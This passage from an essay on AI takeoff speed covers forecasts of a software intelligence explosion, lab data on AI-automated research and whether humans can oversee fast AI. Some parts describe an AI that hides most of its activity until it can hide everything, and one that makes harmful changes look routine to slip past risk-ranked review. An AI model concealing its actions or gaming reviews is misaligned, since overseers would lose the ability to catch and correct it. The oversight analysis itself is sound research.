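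Tadepalli therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improved, AI would finish its tasks ever faster, but research would still be held up by the tasks left to people. If only capability improved, the same chips would supply the same total amount of AI labour, spread over more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve quickly enough.

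For each, Tadepalli calculates a return like Forethought's r, which has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate. The baseline estimate for efficiency is 1.07, based on annual growth of about 2.5-fold in efficiency and 2.4-fold in research staff. By Forethought's formula, each doubling would take only about 4 per cent less time than the last, so any acceleration would be slow at first.

Tadepalli derives the baseline estimate for capability, 3.45, from growth in the length of task that AI can complete and an estimate of how much research work consists of tasks of each length. On these figures, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work each time the length of task it can complete doubles. The estimate relies heavily on 96 test tasks and on the assumption that longer research tasks are harder to automate only because they take longer. Some research work, such as deciding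 which question to study, may be difficult for other reasons.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different input values. Efficiency improved fast enough in 56 per cent of them, capability did in 85 per cent, and both did in 49 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The simulations are better evidence of which condition is harder to meet, because efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of them.

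Estimates of efficiency growth differ widely. The highest in Tadepalli's main calculation is about 3.2-fold a year. In another, most past progress came from changes that help more as models get larger, and changes that help at any size contributed only about 1.1-fold a year. With that figure, the return on efficiency would be about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. The low estimate deserves some weight because a fixed stock of chips limits how large models can become.

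Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so its results describe how far AI could replace human researchers if waiting for chips were not a problem. In the other direction, it leaves out the possibility that an AI with far better research judgement than any person could change the course of the work.

### What the measurements show

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their calculation has three steps:

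1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they assume that tripling the effort triples efficiency.
2. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points.
3. For the process to sustain itself, those seven points have to triple the productivity of research. This requires a gain of about 15 per cent per point, compounded continuously.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that productivity has actually risen by around 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points raise productivity about 1.9-fold, well short of threefold, so each round of improvement produces too little extra research to produce the next. They conclude that AI progress is not currently in a self-sustaining acceleration, though the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

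The 9 per cent is the weakest figure in this calculation. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while staff at Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster, when it had actually made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

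Feedback could also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing to zero, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making existing programs run faster, and less with new model designs.

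In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists describe their calibration as very loose and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is a fair reading, since a threshold of 15 per cent and an estimate of 9 per cent are close given how uncertain both are.

AI companies have better data, but they publish only part of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude still does this work under human supervision.

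According to Tadepalli, Anthropic calculated the measure by dividing its work into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and rating how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. It has not published the categories or the individual ratings, so nobody outside the company can check the total.

If Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole programme would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the other 74 per cent, so the real gain could be larger. Anthropic says it has not found a sustained twofold acceleration. METR estimates roughly a doubling, but with enough uncertainty that the two findings are compatible.

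Anthropic reports that the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress when human review is the bottleneck.

OpenAI's figures also show much heavier use of AI. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced a company chart of the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. Spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. Willison guesses that the steep increase from late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Over 250 working days, $600 a day is $150,000 a year. The company must expect a substantial return on that, but the chart doesn't measure what researchers discover.

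Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. At that rate, faster agents would often still have to wait for people. The figure leaves out failed tasks, so it probably overstates how well agents manage alone.

Anthropic and OpenAI reported all these figures themselves, and both companies sell the systems they describe. The figures are good evidence that researchers now delegate much more work to AI, but weaker evidence about how much this speeds up progress.

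Cunningham and colleagues list data that would help, starting with how much companies spend running AI researchers, for which they found no public figures. They also propose an experiment in which a company randomly gives some teams more researchers and others more computing power. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling only the researchers would add little progress, a large number of fast AI researchers would probably spend most of their time waiting for chips.

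## Whether capability arrives suddenly or in small steps

In the millionfold thought experiment, one very fast system appears in a world where nobody has already built a system half as fast, sold it to customers, or used it to study the next one. If ability and speed instead arrive in small steps, the first millionfold system will have many near-equals and only a modest lead over them. A jump would give people much less chance to prepare, because they could not practise on slightly weaker systems. But small steps do not guarantee a long takeoff, because they can follow one another very quickly.

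### One system or many firms

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors to fund a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep its main inventions to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

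Hanson then described the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, decades before most people used them. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without taking over anything. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

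Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project lacked enough *recursivity*, meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. A better text editor saves an engineer some time but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer. Yudkowsky expected such a process either to stall or to accelerate sharply, because steady progress would require diminishing returns of just the right strength.

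The calculations for a software intelligence explosion suggest that the middle ground is wider than Yudkowsky thought, at least for smaller improvements, because software could improve 32-fold within a year even while progress was slowing. Slowing and accelerating progress diverge as sharply as he expected only over much larger improvements.

Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads grow when a few design choices decide quality, or when winning one round helps a firm win the next. They shrink when firms depend on one another for supplies and when information leaks. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on most of this list but not on which conditions would matter most for AI.

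Today's industry fits Hanson's picture fairly well. AI companies buy chips from the same few suppliers, hire one another's staff and can study one another's products. Cumulative advantage could still favour Yudkowsky's view, because a company whose AI does research well can keep that AI for itself.

Each man was also partly right about what a capable AI would contain. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered everyday knowledge by hand, because he thought an AI would need a huge store of knowledge more than a clever design. Language models need a huge store of knowledge, but they acquire it through one general learning method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

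The engineer J. Storrs Hall, also writing in 2008, objected that many stories of an overnight takeoff are circular. The AI in them redesigns its software, hardware and supply of parts faster than the rest of the world can, which already takes superhuman ability. Hall thought a new human-level AI would do better to specialise in whatever it did best and buy everything else, because it could not keep up with all the other firms improving their products.

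A millionfold speed-up would partly answer Hall's objection, since a human-quality mind running that fast could do the work of a large industry. But anyone who makes this argument has to explain how the first human-level AI became so fast. Today's commercial systems reached their speeds using chips that thousands of people at other companies designed and made.

Goertzel agreed with Hall that a new AI would be wise to earn money, and he doubted that takeoff could happen in five minutes. He thought five years was a reasonable time for an AI to go from human to superhuman ability, which he called a "semihard" takeoff. Five years counts as gradual by the definitions used here, although some governments would need most of that time to pass and enforce a single law.

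### Slightly worse systems first

Christiano made the best-known case for small steps in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. His argument is short:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with almost as much effect on economic growth and military power.
3. So incredibly intelligent AI will arrive in a world that is already changing very fast.

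The first premise relies on competition. A slightly worse version of a product is usually easier to make, and when many people want the product, somebody sells the worse version first. Christiano applied this to self-improvement too, and expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. He argued that if one company could raise the money to train an AI able to take over the world, another could have raised half as much six months earlier and trained a weaker AI that would still have transformed the world, at an enormous profit.

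Paul Christiano defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. AI Impacts quotes him as expecting a similar pattern at other speeds, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

"Slow" is a misleading name for a gradual takeoff. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an AI that can replace people in any work and whose output triples every year. The table shows this case, with people's output growing 3 per cent a year and reaching 100 units in year 4.

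| Year | Output from people | Output from AI | Total | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 1 | 90 | – |
| 1 | 92 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| 2 | 94 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| 3 | 97 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 5 | 103 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

The economy more than doubles between years 0 and 4, before it first doubles in a single year, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. But AI's share of output rises from about 4 per cent in year 1 to three-quarters in year 5. A parliament that noticed the unusual growth in year 2 and took three years to respond would not act until AI had reached that share. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's argument, says that his continuous takeoff is still much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

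Christiano was also not certain that takeoff would be gradual. In a later discussion, he put the chance of a one-year doubling without a four-year doubling before it at about 30 per cent.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section in an online conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that every powerful AI will have slightly worse predecessors, but argued that they may come only hours earlier and may have hardly any effect on the world. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing, for example, would have good reason to do nothing suspicious until it could hide everything.

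Yudkowsky's main example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the machinery in a human brain but nowhere near 10 per cent of our effect on the world. Natural selection produced this difference with relatively few genes, in a short time by evolutionary standards. He infers that a small change to a mind's design can produce a very wide range of new abilities, and that AI developers might come across such a change too.

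Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing in forests, not for being useful. A trait that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly. A factory might halve its noise in a week if nobody there had tried to reduce it before, but not after twenty years of work on the problem. Companies build AI to be useful, so if general ability is useful, they will pay for it early, even if the first general systems are slow or expensive.

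Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He thought Christiano had shown only that AI development differs from evolution, and had then assumed without evidence that AI progress would be smooth. He argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the existence of humans proves that a modest change to an ape's brain can produce a mind capable of building nuclear reactors.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives a better reason to doubt the comparison. Genes change slowly over many generations, while each animal learns quickly during its life, but nearly everything it learns is lost when it dies. Humans began to pass their knowledge on. By the post's estimate, even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. On this account, much of the jump in human capability came when knowledge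 began to accumulate. Developers do not train AI by the same two-level process, and a language model starts out with much of what human culture has accumulated.

This weakens the analogy considerably, though Yudkowsky's argument might still apply to a future AI that could permanently keep and build on everything its copies learned at work. Such an AI might improve much faster than systems that learn mainly during training.

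History gives some idea of how common jumps are. The AI forecaster Katja Grace and her team examined 38 technological trends and found large, well-supported jumps in ten events. They looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so the proportion is too high for technology in general. Another forecaster tried to correct for this and arrived at 24 per cent. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that the probability of a jump near human-level AI was as low as 5 per cent, partly because people had already worked on AI for 60 years.

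Some of the historical jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had improved steadily for years before 1919, but had no effect on the speed record for crossing the Atlantic because none could fly that far without stopping. The first that could was several times faster than any ship. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether general intelligence has such a threshold, so a count of past jumps can't settle their disagreement.

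Yudkowsky also cited an example from AI: AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016 and was far ahead of earlier programs. In a follow-up conversation, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how large that jump was. Christiano attributed it to how little companies had invested in playing Go before DeepMind did. If he is right, such jumps should be rarer in general-purpose AI, on which companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

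### Forecasts from a model and a survey

Tom Davidson quantified the case for small steps in a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. He estimated that an AI at the 20 per cent level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

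Davidson measures progress in *effective compute*, which is the amount of computing used to train a model multiplied by the quality of the software. Doubling the quality counts the same as doubling the computing. His best guess was that the second milestone needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. He then estimated how long the increase would take:

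- With people doing all the research, effective compute in the largest training run would grow about threefold a year. A 10,000-fold increase would take eight years, or about 12 once he modelled human investment and its bottlenecks more carefully.
- If AI does a growing share of research on software and chips, and the economy grows as a result, the time falls to about five years.
- When Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs, the median was about three years. One reason is that if human-level AI turns out to be easy to build, the gap between the milestones can't be very large. Another is that AI may automate its own research before it automates most other work.

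The simulations gave a 10 per cent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 per cent chance of more than 12.5. Davidson's own range was wider, with a 10 per cent chance of less than four months and a 10 per cent chance of more than 20 years. He widened it because the model leaves out some kinds of sudden progress as well as delays in training and deployment.

The three years mostly come before takeoff as defined here, because they end when AI can do all the mental work a human professional can. Davidson's best guess was that AI would then take less than a year to far surpass people. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and he expected human-level AI to increase research effort more than tenfold. If ten times the effort meant ten times the speed, software efficiency would double about every five weeks.

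A model without jumps can therefore predict a hard takeoff. It can't show whether jumps will happen, because Davidson assumes that ability improves continuously with research effort. The size of the gap between the two milestones is also largely guesswork, and it strongly affects the predicted time. Under the simple calculation, a hundredfold gap would take four years to cross instead of eight.

AI researchers as a group are less confident that progress would be so fast. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 of them in autumn 2023. About 300 answered each question about what would follow once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answers were:

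| After machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress becomes dramatically faster | 20% | 80% |
| AI becomes vastly better than people | 10% | 60% |

The researchers also read a short argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. These answers had all hardly changed since the first survey in 2016, although AI had changed a great deal. This suggests either that researchers have a settled view or that few had thought about the subject again.

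Only 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and the wording of the questions had a large effect. Grace and colleagues got a median date of 2047 when they asked about machines doing all tasks, and 2116 when they asked about all occupations. Respondents also expected AI to need 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. If one of those journals accepts any of the results for which OpenAI published complete formal proofs in August 2026, that forecast was nearly twenty years too late.

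### Revenue as evidence

Christiano once suggested testing the two views by how much money AI earns before growth becomes explosive. On his view, general AI systems would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. On the fast view they would earn less, and he guessed anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion. That range spans six factors of ten, so if each is equally likely, every tenfold rise in revenue without a takeoff removes a sixth of the fast view's original probability. Christiano expected revenue of about $1 billion in 2023, which would already have removed a third.

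By 2026 revenue had passed the fourth. Axios relied on unnamed sources for its figure in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), and Reuters relied on a single unnamed source in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). At these rates the two companies would together earn about $135 billion a year, which leaves the fast view with a little under a third of its original probability. Someone who began with even odds should now favour the slow view by about three to one.

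That conclusion depends on whether believers in a fast takeoff ever made the prediction. One of them objected that his view implied nothing about how much AI too weak to cause a takeoff would earn, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly a radioactive element decays. He added that anyone could have foreseen earnings of more than $1 billion, since translation alone was a $60 billion industry. Christiano replied that a fast takeoff does imply that weaker AI will not transform the world first.

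Christiano's reply is right, but so far it rules out very little. AI already brings in $135 billion in revenue, so it did not stay in the laboratory until it became superintelligent. But that is only about a tenth of one per cent of world output, so weaker AI has not transformed the economy yet. If revenue tripled every year, it would take about four more years to reach $10 trillion. For Christiano to be right, AI must therefore spread through the economy for several more years without becoming vastly superhuman. People who expect superintelligence sooner can accept the same growth and still predict a fast takeoff by his test.

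Yudkowsky doubts the test for another reason. He expects regulation and habit to stop weaker AI from changing the economy much, so that world output grows at an ordinary rate until a superintelligent AI suddenly kills everyone. He and Christiano discuss vaccines, which scientists can already design in a day but which take far longer to reach patients. Patients would not notice if AI cut the design time to an hour. Economic growth may therefore be a better measure of regulation than of how quickly AI is improving.

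### Steady curves and sudden scores

Measures of ability avoid this problem. The most widely cited is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here is the time a skilled person needs, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in five minutes. The horizon measures how long and difficult a task the AI can manage, and it has no direct connection with the speed-up factor.

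METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is nearly six doublings in 29 months. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but the January table gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

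These figures support Christiano's picture of many small steps, each slightly better than the last, but they don't suggest that people have a long time to adapt. At one doubling every four months, AI would take about 28 months to go from tasks that take a person 16 hours to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026. A jump since then might not show up in this measure.

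The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such ceiling yet. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which is about 16 points a year. So progress on the index sped up once and has been nearly steady since. This fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's, although the scores would look the same if a fast takeoff were still to come.

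Scores on some individual tests have risen in large jumps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. The same model scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory.

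A steady improvement in skill can produce a jump like this. Suppose a game requires 20 correct decisions in a row. A player who gets each decision right 80 per cent of the time wins about 1 per cent of games, and one who gets 98 per cent right wins about 67 per cent. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which language models seemed to gain abilities suddenly, but the improvement was smooth when researchers used a finer-grained score. Astra is close to the existing trend on the Epoch index, which also suggests that its general ability did not leap.

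The jump still matters to anyone who needs whole tasks done. A company can't use an agent that succeeds 1 per cent of the time, but it may rebuild a department around one that nearly always succeeds. The dates also support both sides. A weaker system came first, as Christiano would expect, but Claude Opus 5 preceded Astra by only six weeks. Yudkowsky had complained that Christiano was implicitly using "before" to mean five years before, when it could mean five days.

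The ARC-AGI-3 results also fit Hanson's view of competition, because Anthropic had the best score in July and OpenAI had it in September. The two companies have similar revenues. Nothing in the public record so far resembles one project leaving all the others behind.

### What happens inside a laboratory

The public record consists mainly of models that companies have chosen to release or describe. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came from a model it had not released, and outsiders learned what the model could do only when the company published them. If a laboratory releases a model every two months, a three-week takeoff could begin and end between two points on Epoch's chart. Sarma and colleagues note that ability could rise quickly inside a laboratory while the economy changed slowly, so outsiders would see little sign of the rise.

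Smooth progress so far is also weak evidence about what comes next, because both sides expect it until AI can do most of its own research. Yudkowsky again uses the example of a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones but keeps growing at 1.001.

The reactor also shows how engineers can predict a threshold before they reach it. When each neutron leads to *k* new ones and *k* is below 1, a single neutron starts a chain of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons on average. That is 10 neutrons when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Fermi's team measured this multiplication as they built the pile in Chicago, so while it was still producing almost no power, they could predict roughly when it would sustain a chain reaction.

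The closest equivalent for AI is how much each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate this from engineers' reports. Sarma and colleagues point out that even a rising share of research done by AI would be ambiguous, since companies may need more automation just to keep progress at its present pace. The best evidence is in the companies' internal records, most of which outsiders cannot see.

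## Whether people can supervise something that acts faster than they do

Staff at an AI company can see records that outsiders cannot, but these help only if somebody reads them in time. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication, raised this problem when the most impressive learning machines played draughts. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) warned that people could lose control of their machines simply by being slow, just as a driver who sees a wall may hit it before he can stop the car.

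A machine that is no cleverer than its operator, only faster, may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism then comes too late to matter. Wiener concluded that human understanding of a machine has to develop as quickly as the machine's performance.

Wiener also saw that an operator can fail even with a working off switch. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles, but they fall over because they can't sense the position of their own limbs. People in charge of a fast machine may likewise not know that they should turn it off until it is too late. In Wiener's example, nothing in the factory happens in a split second, but the owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he has made too many bottles.

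Hutter describes what people would see if they watched a society of machines speed up. At first they could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. If a system ran 50 times faster than people, one person watching continuously would need 50 days to follow each day of activity, and after 100 days would have seen only the first two. Fifty viewers could keep up by dividing the record, but none of them would see all of it. Hutter expects that recording equipment would eventually fall behind too, and people could then measure only coarse statistics about what was happening inside the society.

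In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) suggests giving people a feeling for the difference in speed by showing them a slow-motion video of people at a station, in which hardly anyone seems to move. He then asks the viewer to imagine a year in which AI systems decide and act 10 million times faster than people do. He had tried the argument on about 30 people, showing the video to half of them, and thought that those who saw it spent much longer working out for themselves how things could go wrong.

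One reader calculated from the frame rates that the film slows events by a factor of about 26, far less than the 10 million in the thought experiment. A factor of 26 is close to the speed-up of an ordinary language model today, measured by tokens, so the film is a better illustration of current models.

Other readers objected that thinking faster does not make an AI act equally fast. The energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed, so a drone flying a hundred times faster would need about 10,000 times the energy. An AI that wanted to take over the world would also have to deal with people, who would answer at their usual pace. Critch's defenders replied that a fast AI could hold thousands of conversations at once, and that an AI that found ways to avoid waiting for people would have an advantage over one that waited.

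### The argument in premises

The worry about oversight (people checking what an AI does, with the power to correct or stop it) can be set out as follows:

1. A fast system can do serious harm in less time than a person needs to react.
2. A person needs a certain amount of time to review a piece of work, however quickly the system produced it.
3. If the system produces work faster than people can review it, unreviewed work accumulates.
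4. So people cannot effectively oversee a system that is much faster than they are.

The first premise is true even of software that does not think. On 1 August 2012, a faulty trading program at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A thinking system could also plan while people are still reacting. People take about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. In that time, a system with a speed-up factor of 50 gets 12.5 seconds of thought, and one with a factor of a million gets nearly three days.

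But a system's planning harms nobody until the system sends an order, a message or a command. Its owners can control what it can do without restricting its thinking, and many of its possible actions are slow. A system that can act only by asking a person to carry a box across a room can act no faster than that person, even if it thinks a million times faster. The premise that people can't supervise a faster system is strongest where an action takes effect inside a computer, as Knight's trades did.

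It also matters whether people can undo the act. If an agent puts a faulty change into a program, an engineer can usually restore the previous version, so the only harm from a late review is the damage done in the meantime. But if the agent sends a stolen document to a stranger, nobody can make the stranger forget its contents. Wiener was concerned with action "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene before it is complete. Both conditions are necessary, because people can repair a reversible mistake afterward and have time to stop a slow one.

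Some mistakes can be undone only for a while. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a flaw in AI research can end up in a trained model. The developers might then have to retrain the model to remove the flaw, if they can detect it at all.

The second premise needs qualifying because people don't have to read everything. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 2,500 hours, more than a working year, to read the million lines of the Bun port, but a test suite could check much of the code's behavior in far less time. Human review time limits how quickly people can settle questions that can't be checked automatically, such as whether a change is a good idea or whether the tests cover the right things.

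People may even get slower at answering those questions. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Someone who has stopped reading a program will need longer to judge a change to it, so people could end up able to review less while the amount of work to review grows.

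A manager who doesn't understand a change can still refuse to let it touch customers' bank details, so Bodkin and colleagues go too far in concluding that approval without comprehension is meaningless. But such a manager can only enforce rules about what the change may affect, and would miss a fault that broke none of them.

### Two hundred changes and twenty checks

The third premise is a matter of arithmetic. If a company's agents make 200 changes to its software every day and its engineers have time to check 20 of them properly, the other 180 don't get a proper check.

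If the company checks every change before release, it can release 20 a day. If the agents kept producing 200 a day, 3,600 changes would be queued after 20 working days, and a new one would wait 180 working days to be checked. In practice the agents would have to pause, and the system would run at a tenth of its pace. If the company instead lets the agents run at full speed, 180 changes a day go out unchecked.

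It can also choose something in between:

| Share of changes that people must check before release | Changes released per day | Released without a check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 25% | 80 | 60 |
| 10% | 200 | 180 |

In every row, the share checked multiplied by the number released is 20. The company can't raise one without lowering the other unless it adds reviewers or speeds up each check.

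The two worries about a very fast AI therefore come from the same choice, which is how much the system waits for people. The top row shows interaction starvation, where the system spends most of its time waiting. In the bottom row, it hardly waits, and people have lost track of what it does. A system can't be fully in both conditions for the same decisions, but a company that chooses a middle row will have some of both problems.

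Greater speed makes the choice harder. If the agents became ten times as fast and produced 2,000 changes a day, checking every change would hold them to one per cent of their pace, while running them at full speed would leave 99 per cent of their work unchecked. Full checking would also mean giving up 1,980 changes a day instead of 180.

The choice is less stark if the company picks its 20 checks well. Suppose four of the 200 daily changes are harmful, and engineers recognise every harmful change they check. If they choose 20 changes at random, they catch on average two harmful ones in a five-day week and miss 18. If they instead check the 20 riskiest changes, and these usually include three of the four harmful ones, they catch about 15 a week and miss five. The other 180 changes can go out at once, so the agents run at nearly full speed.

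With ranking, nobody looks at a dangerous change that appears safe, so an AI that wanted to get something past its reviewers would try to make it look routine. Some random checks are a sensible precaution, because the AI can't predict which changes they will cover.

Random checks are also good at revealing a common fault, even though they miss most instances of it. If a fraction *q* of all work is faulty, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one fault is

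1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues use this to plan audits in which developers have to explain their AI-assisted work to an independent examiner. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits.

In the example above, where 2 per cent of changes are harmful, one day's 20 checks have a 33 per cent chance of finding a harmful change, and a week's 100 checks have an 87 per cent chance. By the end of that week, about 18 harmful changes have gone out, which is tolerable if engineers can find and reverse them. Random checking gives little protection against a rare disaster. If one change in 10,000 is catastrophic, the agents produce one about every 50 days, and random checking has a one-in-ten chance of stopping it.

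People can oversee a much faster system when its mistakes are common enough to show up in a sample and mild enough to undo, so it is too sweeping to conclude that they can't supervise anything that acts faster than they do. When a single mistake would be irreversible, people need to check the action before it takes effect, and the system has to wait. How much speed the company gives up depends on how many actions carry that risk and whether anyone can identify them in advance.

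### A company that doubled its output

Companies have begun to face this choice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for output per engineer to double within a year. The measure was the number of *pull requests*, proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the program. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

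The company reached its target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By comparing developers before and after they adopted AI tools, and adjusting for changes that affected everybody, He and colleagues attributed only part of the increase, a factor of about 1.5, to the tools. Whatever the cause, reviewers had more work on average, because the company's total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The median request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

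| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of requests that no person reviewed therefore rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Because the total number of requests tripled, the number of unreviewed ones rose roughly ninefold. People also reviewed more requests than before, but most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

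The company's delays show it moving from one setting to the other. During 2025 the queue grew until the slowest tenth of requests took more than about 66 hours from first draft to completion. Delays then fell in early 2026 because the company let more of its changes skip human review and, late in the period, let automated systems approve some of them. People were not reviewing any faster. Among requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 114 hours at the peak and still took more than around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase.

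The share of requests that developers accepted fell only slightly, from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reversed an earlier change also fell a little. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in software quality, and they are right to claim no more than that. The acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality once the standard for acceptance has changed. The reversal rate is more informative, because it should have risen if the missing reviews had been catching many obvious faults. But developers reverse a change only when they notice a problem, so neither rate would reflect a security hole that nobody has found yet or code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

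This matters especially for AI oversight, where people want to catch a system that does something harmful and hides it. Steady reversal rates are reassuring about ordinary bugs, but people can learn almost nothing from them about concealed ones.

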